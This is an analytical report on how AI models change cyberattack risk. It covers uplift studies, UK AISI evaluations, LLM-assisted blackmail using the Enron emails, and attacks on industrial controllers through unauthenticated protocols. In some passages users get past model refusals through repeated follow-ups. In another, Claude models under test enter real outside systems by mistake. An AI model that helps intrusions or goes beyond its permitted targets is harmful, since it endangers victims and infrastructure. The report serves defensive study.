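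The AI models helped participants little. Most differences were too small to rule out chance, and almost nobody finished the two harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave these novices basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. The models refused to answer half of the participants with AI, and about a fifth of all participants with AI needed three or more follow-ups to get past a refusal.

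That result was out of date within months. Sperisen and colleagues repeated the challenges with Claude Code and the 4.6 versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models, all publicly available. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used plain prompts that contained no security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

By the retest, the models were newer and worked as *agents*, which carry out commands themselves. A novice with a chatbot still had to understand its advice and type the commands, and many evidently could not. But the retest did not use actual novices, and no defenders were watching the target systems. It shows that an unskilled person can probably exploit a neglected machine, but not that the same person could get through a well-monitored company network.

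*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a test network closer to a company's. The researchers recruited 40 people and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). They gave one member of each pair Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each person had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, which had an exposed outer part and protected internal parts. The researchers also let the model work alone.

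| | People with the model | People without it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Attacked targets outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The model alone found many weaknesses in the outer network but never got further. People using the model did get further, mostly by telling it when to abandon one route and try another. The best individual result came from someone without AI, so expertise still mattered a lot among the top performers. All 40 participants broke into the outer network, so they were not complete beginners.

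Twelve of the 13 people who reached the internal network with the model's help got in through the same web application. Two of the three who reached it without AI used a gateway that nobody using the model got through. Attackers who share a model may therefore try the same ways in, which would help a defender who runs that model first. Yu and colleagues tested only one model, so this is a guess.

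The largest comparison, a contest on the training platform Hack The Box, is harder to interpret. In it, 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of 958 human teams. Teams had registered as either AI-assisted or human, so the two groups may have differed in skill from the start. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports the largest advantage among lower-ranked teams, but SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the opposite.

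### Models working alone

The more a model can do by itself, the less its user's skill matters. UK AISI found that in 2023 models could do security tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. In 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically need ten or more years of experience.

AISI also estimates a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. At the newer rate, the horizon grows about 5.9-fold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold at the older rate. AISI limits how much text a model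 may process per task to keep results comparable, and says this understates what the best models can do.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's multi-step simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI had directed Mythos Preview to attack and given it network access, so it did not have to find a target or break into the network.

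A model can also break into a system when nobody wants it to. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models under test entered real outside systems because a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. Nobody involved wanted to harm the victims, so defenders can no longer assume that every intruder is a person with a motive.

### What access limits hold back

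Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview to selected users. Check Point Research cites a test on the Firefox browser in which Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6, a public model, produced 2. But Opus 4.6 was among the models that solved all the challenges in the retest by Sperisen and colleagues. Restricting the best model protects hardened software for a while but does much less for a server with a known, unpatched flaw.

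Companies that run models for their customers can also refuse requests, watch for abuse and ban accounts. Refusals slowed people down in the AISI trial, and monitoring exposed the extortion of the 17 organisations. Attackers can get around these controls by using stolen account keys, which Check Point Research found criminals collecting in bulk, or by running an *open-weight* model, which anybody can download and use on their own computers without supervision.

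Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) measures the gap for one stage of an attack, installing a program that persists on a compromised machine. With three attempts per task and the same supporting software, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 completed 86 of 203 tasks. Among the open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-pro completed 77, GLM-5.2 64 and Kimi K2.6 56. GPT-5.6's lead over DeepSeek-V4-pro is small, but the test did not include Mythos.

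Schneier goes further and says that small open models, especially in groups, are just as good as the leading ones. The benchmark does not quite support that, but his practical conclusion that supervision by the big companies gains a few months at best holds up better. If the 4.7-month doubling time continues, an open model six months behind could handle tasks about 40% as long as the leading model can, and would reach the leading model's present level in six months.

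### Do exploits cause attacks?

The evidence so far concerns what people could do with a model, which Saxe argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* is a bad guide to how much they will do. He was answering commentators who expected Mythos to cause a surge in attacks, and he points out that similar predictions have failed before. People expected huge increases in phishing from convincing chatbots, in phone fraud from cloned voices, and in misinformation from deepfakes. All three tools are now nearly free and need no special skill, yet criminals have adopted them gradually and only for some jobs.

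Saxe's explanation is that attackers look for the easiest way to reach their goals, which for most of them is still simple phishing, stolen passwords or a well-known flaw. A shortage of new vulnerabilities was not holding them back, so a larger supply changes little. Using a new exploit against real targets also takes more skill and equipment than sending better phishing messages. Attackers also work in organisations, where habits and colleagues slow the adoption of anything new. Saxe accepts that attackers' use of AI is growing, and he wants analysts to ask which groups a new model would unblock and what those groups would then do.

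Some of the figures support him. In Garrity's count for the first half of 2026, the number of newly attacked flaws rose far more slowly than the number of published ones, although Mythos Preview existed for only part of that time. The work-averse attacker in the economic models would also keep using an old method as long as it is profitable.

The figures on cybercrime are more worrying. They are consistent with a large effect from AI, though they do not isolate one. A reader of Saxe's essay replied that internet crime losses reported to the FBI had grown from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, an average of about 38% a year. AI cannot explain the early part of that rise, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, and the totals also depend on how many victims report. Healey quotes more recent figures, including a 75% increase in malicious packages found in public software libraries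 and a 35% increase in intrusions into cloud services. He also cites a summary in which several measures of the frequency and severity of cybercrime have roughly doubled since 2025.

Saxe's argument is strongest for people who already attack for a living. It applies less well to people who wanted to attack but could not. The Japan Times (2024) reported the arrest of a 25-year-old man on suspicion of making malware with free AI tools. He told police that he wanted "easy money" and thought he "could do anything" with AI. Saxe tells analysts to look for people like him. However, would-be criminals could already rent exploit kits, and a model adds most where no kit existed.

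### More attackers, or busier ones

The number of successful attacks is the number of attackers, multiplied by how many attempts each one makes and by the share of attempts that succeed. AI could raise any of the three, and a total such as the FBI's can't be used on its own to tell which one rose.

The known cases mostly show individual attackers getting more done. One operator extorted 17 organisations, and one or a few people breached nine Mexican agencies. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* mentions a Russian-speaking attacker who, according to Amazon's analysts, used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. In these cases AI made up for the attackers' lack of time at least as much as their lack of skill.

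The evidence that AI has created new attackers is weaker. The British ransomware seller is probably one, and the retest by Sperisen and colleagues suggests that many more people could become attackers if they wanted to. But nobody has a reliable count of attackers, with or without AI. Anthropic concluded from 832 banned accounts that the old ways of telling high-risk from low-risk attackers no longer work as well, so defenders also find it harder to judge who is behind an attack.

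If a few busy people cause most of the harm, arresting one of them prevents many attacks, and the fear of prison still protects many victims. If the harm comes from thousands of newcomers, each arrest prevents few attacks, and some newcomers will not be thinking about prison. The boy from Osaka announced his attack beforehand and reported its success live on social media. Police traced it to him while they were investigating a different group of minors.

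## Giving small and low-value targets little protection

Busier attackers and new attackers both need more victims, and most of the organisations they could attack are small. Low-value targets, such as village charities, dental practices and ten-person firms, have usually spent very little on security, and for years few of them suffered for it.

### "Nobody would bother with us"

Owners who think this way set their security budget by how attractive a target they think they are. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the British government's yearly survey of attacks on organisations, found that 30% of micro businesses (one to nine employees) gave security a low priority, compared with none of the large businesses (250 or more employees). The true gap may be a little smaller, because the person answering for a micro business is often the boss, while the person answering for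 a large one may be an employee describing the bosses' priorities.

Money is also a constraint. Someone at a small health and social care company told the interviewers that the economy had strained the business, and that it couldn't just say "here's 18 grand, go and buy new computer systems".

Lawmakers have reasoned similarly. The EU's NIS2 directive, which sets security duties for organisations in important sectors, generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a firm of any size, so exempting small firms is easy to defend as long as attackers seldom target them.

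Murphy and Stone say in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that giving these targets little protection looked rational. A company spends according to the damage it expects from attacks, so one that expects no attack spends almost nothing. It then treats a quiet year as a reason to keep the same budget, and its spending tends to jump only after a break-in.

### Attacks by size of organisation

DSIT's survey covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Its results show what firms of different sizes noticed over 12 months and how they had prepared.

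| | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a breach or attack | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Suffered a cyber crime | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |
| Had a board member responsible for security | 29% | 37% | 52% | 68% |
| Reviewed the risks from direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

Small firms are right to think that they attract less trouble than large ones, but the difference is small relative to their size. A large business has at least 27 times as many employees as a micro business and is only about 1.6 times as likely to report a breach or attack. Mass attacks explain most of why the difference is so small. Phishing reached 38% of all businesses, and spammers have no reason to exclude small firms.

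Most of these attacks did little harm. The median firm put the cost of its worst incident at £0, and only one in 20 of the affected micro and small firms put it at £4,000 or more. Since 42% of micro firms noticed an incident, a micro firm's chance of losing that much in a year was about 2%. On those figures, it was reasonable for the health and social care company not to spend the £18,000.

The figures probably understate the harm to small firms. DSIT can count only the incidents that firms notice, and firms without monitoring notice fewer. It also warns that a survey of this size measures rare, very expensive incidents badly. Firms that closed after an attack would be missing from the survey altogether. The share of businesses reporting any breach or attack had fallen from 50% to 43% a year earlier. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) attributes this mainly to fewer micro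 and small firms identifying phishing. They may have received less of it, or the messages may have become harder to recognise.

Ransomware hit about 1% of British businesses, or roughly 14,000 firms, down from 3% in each of the two previous surveys. The fall is evidence against an early AI-driven surge in ransomware, but the interviews ended about four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

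Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), a yearly analysis of incidents supplied by almost a hundred organisations, reports that about 96% of ransomware victims of known size had fewer than 1,000 employees. Ransomware gangs therefore don't go only after big companies. Verizon also concludes that ransomware affects small organisations disproportionately, but the 96% doesn't show that, because firms of this size make up well over 96% of all firms in most countries. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* describes the smallest organisations alone as the overwhelming majority of businesses and charities. Larger companies may well be at greater risk per firm.

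Verizon reports that many of the gangs try as many organisations as possible and hope that some will pay, with little regard for industry or revenue. In 38% of cases the victim had lost control of a password or similar credential, and in 29% it had an unpatched device at the edge of its network, such as a firewall. Attackers can use a program to search for both weaknesses without knowing anything about the company.

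Larger organisations are more likely to stop an attack once it starts. *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), from Sophos, which sells security products, reports that 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped ransomware attacks before the criminals could encrypt files or begin extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees. The furniture maker is far smaller than even the smallest group in the report and would probably do worse.

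A small firm can also be a valuable target, because larger customers may have given it access to their systems or data. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) found that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, a 60% increase on the year before. Many of those third parties were presumably large software and cloud companies, so the figure doesn't measure the risk from small suppliers. Still, more than half of Britain's large businesses do not review the security of their direct suppliers.

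Well before AI, the old assumption therefore held for targeted attacks but not for mass attacks. Herley's advice that everyone should defend against mass attacks already applied to even the smallest firms.

### Trailing-edge organisations

Murphy and Stone argue that AI will also undermine the part that was right. They call firms that rely on old software, understaff their security teams and install patches late *trailing-edge organizations*. "Leading-edge" firms, such as the biggest technology companies, expect attacks from governments and have the money and staff to respond. Some trailing-edge firms are large. One of Murphy and Stone's main examples is Equifax, the American credit agency that lost records on about 148 million people in 2017.

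Researchers who ask whether AI favours attackers or defenders often assume that defenders will use whatever AI offers them. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, in which extra investment by both sides helps attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high, because defenders can then find nearly every flaw before an attacker does. A company that does not respond gets none of this benefit and loses ground even if the technology favours defenders overall.

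Their case has two parts. The first is that cheaper attacks bring in more attackers and lift more small targets above the break-even point.

Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make attackers harder to identify. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits, such as the code it reuses, the hours it works or how it names files. A model can write fresh code for each victim and work around the clock. If they are right, AI would also give attackers less reason to fear prison. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's monitoring exposed the extortionist who attacked 17 organisations, but it could not have detected someone running an open-weight model at home.

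The second part of Murphy and Stone's argument concerns speed. While building a test of AI attacking ability, one of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to exploit several serious, publicly known flaws within hours, giving it only the published descriptions and the history of changes to the code. In the UK figures they cite, just 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Even a firm that improved enough to meet that standard would still leave attackers most of the two weeks to exploit a flaw. They conclude that trailing-edge firms cannot simply catch up with today's best defenders, because attacks will be faster by then.

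This argument is convincing for patching but too pessimistic about security in general. A firm without *two-factor authentication* (a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone) would gain a great deal by adopting the practices good defenders already use. The share of British businesses that require two-factor authentication rose from 40% to 47% between the last two surveys, while the share that trained staff in security stayed at 19%.

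Murphy and Stone give three answers to the objection that small firms need not worry because a break-in may still cost them less than preventing it. If attacks rise across the economy, thousands of firms will try to hire scarce security staff at once. Repairs are also slow. Before its breach, Equifax had spent two years on a modernisation plan and had still missed several of the plan's main goals. And much of the damage falls on customers, whose losses never appear in the firm's accounts.

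The last answer is the strongest because it holds even if no wave of attacks arrives. The staffing argument is weaker, since models can do some of the missing work. Murphy and Stone agree that AI could help defenders keep an inventory of their machines, review code and spot suspicious traffic, but each company's network is different, and fitting these tools to it takes money and people. Firms do benefit with little effort when the large companies that make their software use AI to find and fix flaws. A tiny firm that rents its email, storage and accounts system from these companies may therefore be better protected than a mid-sized one with its own old servers.

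### Extortion written for one victim

Language models could let an attacker reach as many targets as a mass attack while tailoring the attack to each one, which Carlini and colleagues describe as combining breadth with depth.

Ordinary ransomware can be used against almost anyone, because almost everyone wants their files back. People with good backups can refuse to pay, so many gangs now also copy the files and threaten to publish them, which is called *double extortion*. Even so, 69% of ransomware victims in Verizon's data did not pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. These results give criminals a reason to look for a more persuasive threat.

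Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could find sensitive information in stolen data, using half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first searched for passwords, comparing language models with a standard tool that companies use to stop secrets from leaking.

| | Standard tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
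| Passwords found | just over 300 | over 600 |
| Precision (share of finds that were real) | just under 70% | over 95% |
| Cost of searching all the emails | about $1.50 | about $60 to $100 |

The model was clearly better and more expensive. The researchers calculated that, if checking false positives cost nothing, the model was worth using once a password was worth more than 40 cents. A modern mailbox would yield fewer passwords, because people emailed them to each other far more often in Enron's day.

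The next test was of a task that none of the older tools performed. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of one employee's emails at a time and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. It correctly inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague. No single message revealed the affair, so the model had to notice that he discussed groceries with one woman and arranged secret meetings with another. In a separate test on 540 photos from one researcher's phone, models found relatives' birth dates and addresses, and medical details from a scanned invoice.

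Based on this kind of result, Carlini, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), suggests that almost everyone has something on their computer that could be used to blackmail them, such as an affair, a lie on a CV or cheating in an exam. The Enron test supports a weaker claim, because it found one affair in 150 mailboxes and nobody tested how many people would pay to keep such things quiet. Some commenters on the forum LessWrong also expect blackmail to lose some of its force if it becomes common. However, the extortionist whom Anthropic caught was already setting ransoms according to each victim's finances.

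Price was the main obstacle in 2025. Reading all the Enron mail closely enough to find the affair would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per employee. If one person in 100 pays a blackmailer $1,000, the blackmailer collects an average of $10 per mailbox. That is a loss when reading each mailbox costs $20, but a profit of $8 if the price falls tenfold. These numbers are only illustrative, but a tenfold fall would not be unusual. GPT-4o-mini, one of the cheap models in the password test, cost less than a hundredth as much as the original GPT-4 did at launch and was more accurate.

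Since then some capable models have become small enough to run at home. In November 2026 Willison wrote about using Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese open-weight model, on a laptop. Its user pays for electricity instead of paying a company for every email the model reads. A laptop would be slow to process half a million emails, but a blackmailer who has broken into one small firm has far fewer to read.

About 74% of British businesses keep secure copies of their data with a cloud service. These backups let them recover files that attackers encrypt, but don't help if attackers publish the files.

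### Language as a hidden barrier

Some people have also been protected, perhaps without noticing, because criminals could not read their language. To test this, Carlini and colleagues translated 1,000 of the Enron documents, half of which contained passwords. The standard tool did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English. In Japanese it found 233 passwords, roughly 100 fewer, and in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin only 21. The language model's count varied by no more than about 6% between languages.

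A criminal could have avoided part of this problem by translating the stolen text into English first. Machine translation was good enough well before 2025, and the researchers used a commercial service to prepare the documents. Conversation is harder to translate convincingly, because a fraudster has to write to a Japanese accountant in the right tone, understand the reply and answer it before the accountant becomes suspicious. The Enron experiment measured only password searches, so it gives no direct evidence on how much models help with such conversations.

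Verizon's regional figures suggest that working in a language other than English never gave much protection against phishing. Phishing was the way in for 12% of breaches in North America, 15% in Asia and the Pacific, 20% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 28% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The comparison is crude, because each region contains many languages, including English, and the shares depend on which other attacks succeeded there. Verizon also warns that its coverage varies by region. A small firm in Osaka or Dhaka may still have been safer than a similar firm in Ohio, but it has less reason to rely on that now.

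### The case of LessWrong

LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI researchers, has openly defended its light protection. The day after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, a LessWrong administrator posted *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, asking users not to keep highly sensitive information in drafts or private messages. The small team that runs the forum often chooses speed over security, as many start-ups do.

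The administrator argued that LessWrong is not a high-value target because it holds little that professional criminals want. After a break-in, a program would most likely scan the database for passwords, cryptocurrency keys and keys to AI services, and ignore the rest. Somebody with a grudge might want the private messages, but most people with grudges do not commit crimes over them. The team had no immediate plans to change anything, and the cost of a dedicated security audit was not yet quite low enough to justify one. (It had, however, run recent models over its own code and found some vulnerabilities.)

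One commenter found this too complacent, because some of the forum's users later take important jobs and no one can undo a leak. He proposed emailing all users a copy of their old private messages and then deleting the messages from the site. A member of the team replied that he would hate to lose old conversations, and put the chance of someone publishing them all below 5%.

The team is probably right about what most thieves want today. But a program that looks only for keys and passwords works like the standard tool in the Enron experiment, and a thief with a cheap enough model could also read every message. The administrator mentioned automated blackmail as a possibility, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon it will become worthwhile.

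The more awkward problem is that a leak would hurt the people who wrote the messages much more than the forum. Warning these users was a good partial remedy, because they can now have sensitive conversations elsewhere. The warning does less to protect old messages, since the forum does not normally delete users' data on request, and its operators say that rebuilding the software to do so would take many months of work. Customers of most small firms get no warning.

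### What a small organisation can still leave out

Spending in proportion to risk still makes sense. The furniture maker does not need a team watching its network at night, or a plan for resisting a foreign intelligence service that would spend months breaking in. People who can run that sort of operation are still scarce, and they still have more valuable targets.

A small business can no longer skip basic protection because it is small. Automatic updates, two-factor authentication and a backup that an intruder cannot reach cost little and stop a good share of mass attacks. Only 43% of micro businesses required two-factor authentication in 2025, up from 35% a year before. AI has not yet made these measures obsolete. In Verizon's data, which end in November 2025, less than 2.5% of the malicious software that attackers made with AI help used uncommon techniques.

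Risk also has to include harm to other people. WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread around the world in 2017, caused more than $4 billion in losses and brought in only about $250,000 in ransoms. A law that exempts organisations by headcount is based on the assumption that small ones can do only small damage. That assumption is reasonable for a furniture maker, but not for a rural water utility or a five-person payroll company that holds the bank details of 50,000 people.

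The cheapest defence against tailored extortion is to hold less data. An intruder cannot read a file that the firm has deleted, however good the intruder's model is. About one British business in seven told DSIT that it held personal data without protection such as encryption or anonymisation. Some of that data is probably years old and no longer useful to the business, but a blackmailer could still use it.

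## Relying on obscure protocols and closed designs

Few attackers used to think a rural water utility was worth the trouble, and most of those who did would not have known how to work its pumps. The equipment used unfamiliar protocols, ran programs that hardly anyone outside the manufacturer had read, and was supposedly on its own network. The utility was relying partly on *security through obscurity*, which is protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works or that it exists.

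### Secret keys and secret designs

Cryptographers have distrusted protection that relies on secret designs since the nineteenth century. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything but the key. Encryption methods such as AES follow this rule, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle.

An army can replace a leaked key the same afternoon, but if the design of its cipher machine leaks, it has to replace every machine. Designs are also harder to keep secret than keys, because everyone who builds, repairs or buys the system has a copy.

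People who defend obscurity usually make a modest claim, that as one layer among several it raises the attacker's cost. That is true, but it mostly raises the fixed cost. Suppose an expert needs $50,000 worth of time to work out an undocumented controller that 1,000 plants use. Spread over all of them, the secrecy costs the attacker $50 per plant. If a model can do the same work for $500, it costs 50 cents. A strong password that differs from plant to plant is a better obstacle, because the attacker has to defeat it 1,000 times. (The figures are illustrative.)

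Secrecy can also hide a weakness from the people who rely on the system. TETRA is a radio standard from the 1990s that police, emergency services and some utilities use in many countries. The European standards body ETSI gave TETRA's ciphers only to companies that agreed to keep them confidential. In 2023 the Dutch firm Midnight Blue, which had extracted the ciphers from a radio, revealed that one cipher cut its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion keys, which an ordinary laptop can try in about a minute. Independent cryptographers would probably have noticed this in the 1990s if ETSI had published the ciphers. ETSI has since decided to publish them.

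Siemens had a similar problem with two families of industrial controllers, the S7-1200 and S7-1500. For years it protected them partly with a secret key shared by every controller in a family. In 2022 researchers at the security company Claroty extracted the key from one controller, which weakened the protection of all the others. By then Siemens had begun to give each device its own key in newer versions. Both extractions took rare specialists, so the secrets lasted as long as few such people looked for them.

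### Controllers that accept commands from anyone

A *programmable logic controller* is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors according to a program loaded by its owner. Many controllers communicate through Modbus, a protocol that the American company Modicon published in 1979. A Modbus message contains the number of the intended device, a code for the action (such as reading or writing a value) and the data. On the original cables, it also carried a checksum for detecting errors caused by electrical noise. Nothing in the message identifies the sender, so the controller will open a valve in response to any well-formed command to do so, whoever sent it.

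Sending control messages without passwords or encryption was reasonable when the cables ran only inside the plant, because anyone who could send a message could also walk over and turn a valve by hand. Early controllers had little computing power to spare for encryption. Engineers also had good reason to fear that a forgotten password could stop an operator from shutting down a machine in an emergency. Later, plants connected these cables to office networks and the office networks to the internet, but kept using the same unprotected messages.

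The older Siemens S7 protocol has much the same weakness. Siemens controllers can require a password, but the owner has to turn this on. More secure versions of both protocols now exist, though old equipment often can't use them. Fortune (2026) points out that industrial equipment stays in service for decades and that utilities may put off updates to avoid interrupting operations.

Modbus was obscure only because almost nobody outside industry had a reason to read its public specification. Siemens did not publish the S7 protocol, but outsiders worked it out and put free programming libraries online. The people who understood such protocols mostly worked for plants and their suppliers. Anyone else who wanted to practise needed a controller, the manufacturer's software and preferably something for the controller to control. The plant's isolation was supposed to keep out the few who had all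 this. Plants thus relied on rare knowledge, rare equipment and isolation for the protection that passwords provide elsewhere.

SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* calls the reliance on obscure protocols and closed designs "a thin layer of security by obscurity" and, citing the industrial security company Dragos, declares it over. Figures from late 2025 suggest that it was only partly over, since finding a controller and reading its values had become routine but hardly anyone tried to change them. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the network company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated Modbus read requests in three months, aimed at 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. All the attempts to write new values came from one machine.

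### Scripts for Siemens controllers

By the following summer, US agencies were warning that attackers had begun to practise sending commands too, with help from AI. On 19 August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the departments responsible for energy and the environment issued joint advisory AA26-231A. In NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the agencies describe attackers who use internet scanning services to find Siemens controllers in the United States that run outdated software or have a default password or no password. The attackers then connect with AI-written scripts that look like ordinary monitoring tools.

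The scripts can read and change a controller's memory, settings and control program. The agencies observed both, and judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption. The targets were mostly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The advisory lists the damage such access could cause but reports no actual damage.

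The attackers relied on known vulnerabilities, published information about the controllers and one of the free libraries for the S7 protocol, so they did not need AI to uncover any secrets. AI saved them the work of learning all this and turning it into a program, and it let them revise the program quickly when something failed. The agencies say this reduces the expertise and time required "dramatically". They offer no measurement and don't explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-generated, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the account is consistent with the design of Modbus and S7, which had never checked who was sending a command, so an outsider only had to learn how to write one.

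The same weakness makes the scripts hard to detect, because an intruder's command looks like an engineer's. The agencies therefore advise owners to watch for unusual activity, such as a connection from a computer no engineer uses or a change made without a work order.

The agencies do not name the attackers or link them to any country, as *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) also notes. Greig cites Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos and thinks attackers used to lack expertise but now need only time, and increasingly little of it. Frenos sells tests of industrial networks, but the agencies agree with Proctor on this point.

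### The lockouts at water utilities

In a separate campaign that began three weeks before the Siemens advisory, intruders locked American water utilities out of their own controllers. The alerts that the FBI and CISA issued on 30 July do not mention AI, and the controllers that the FBI identified were made by Rockwell Automation, not Siemens.

The method was simple. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the intruders connected to controllers that were directly reachable from the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses. Operators could then no longer see what the equipment was doing or, in some cases, control it. Some utilities had flooding, and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

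Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI by the end of July. A week later, CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) raised the count to at least 12. CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July alone, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Some residents had to boil their water, but CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

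Officials suspected groups linked to Iran, with which the United States had been at war since February. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at the end of July that intelligence agencies had not reached a definite conclusion. There was still no official attribution on 12 August, according to OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). Jones's *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (2026) still described the Iranian link as suspected on 20 August.

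The confusion arose partly because the government had issued a third warning, which does name Iran. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) dates from the spring, and in July the agencies extended it to cover Siemens and Schneider Electric equipment. Iranian-affiliated attackers have targeted Siemens controllers, but this does not show that they wrote the AI-generated scripts.

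The water intrusions are good evidence that obscurity had already failed to protect exposed controllers, because the intruders apparently needed neither a new exploit nor an AI model. They are much weaker evidence about what AI adds. If the attackers were linked to Iran, as suspected, they were also capable of learning the protocols without AI.

### Plans for industrial attacks

Locking out an operator takes one step, but more serious sabotage can take a long series of steps. In October, Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that Frenos had tested whether AI models could work out such a series. The researchers gave ten models information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked for the steps to a particular goal. They ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan.

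| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best models | about 90% |
| Three other models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Nobody tested these plans on equipment, so a success means only that the plan met the researchers' standard. The models also received information that a real attacker would first have to collect. The results are impossible to check because Frenos did not name the models, and the company sells its services to the operators these results would worry. Surprisingly, some frontier models did worse than an open-weight one. Refusals might explain this, but this is a guess.

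The 36.2% may matter most to defenders, because anyone can run an open-weight model without supervision. An attacker can also ask repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 36.2% chance of producing a good plan, three attempts would produce at least one 74% of the time. But some goals are probably too hard for the model however often it tries. The attacker would also have to recognise the good plan among the bad ones, and a person who can do that needs less help.

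The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on carrying out attacks rather than describing them. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released up to February 2026, which had to attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. The models did better the more computing the researchers allowed them, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker can therefore make up for some lack of skill by spending money on computing.

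### Programs without source code

Attacking the software inside a controller is harder than sending the controller commands, partly because the manufacturer usually keeps the source code to itself. Programmers write source code with meaningful names and explanatory comments. A compiler translates it into numerical instructions for the processor and discards the comments and most of the names. Customers get only these instructions, which are called *firmware* in a device such as a controller.

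Specialists can recover part of the program's logic with tools such as Ghidra, which is free from the NSA, but the output is long and has numbers in place of the original names. An expert could spend weeks working out which part handled passwords, and few wanted to do that for a controller they had never heard of. Closed source therefore discouraged attackers, although it didn't remove any flaws.

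Language models are well suited to reading such code because they can suggest what thousands of unnamed functions probably do. In September 2026 the security company Forescout reported how well Claude could adapt an existing exploit for one WAGO controller to a similar model. The exploit was based on a flaw public since 2021. Forescout's researchers gave Claude the exploit, the second controller's firmware and the controller itself, but no source code and no debugger to watch the controller's memory.

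Claude Sonnet 4.6 first found a different possible flaw, which may have been new, but the researchers put it aside. It then crashed the controller but failed to take control of it. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, showed it where in the firmware to look and helped it interpret individual functions. This last stage cost $535.74 in fees and took eight and a half hours over several days. Once the exploit worked, Claude needed only 12 minutes to write two small programs that ran on the controller. When the researchers asked for a more capable one to control the device remotely, Claude's code overwrote the wrong part of memory and permanently destroyed the controller.

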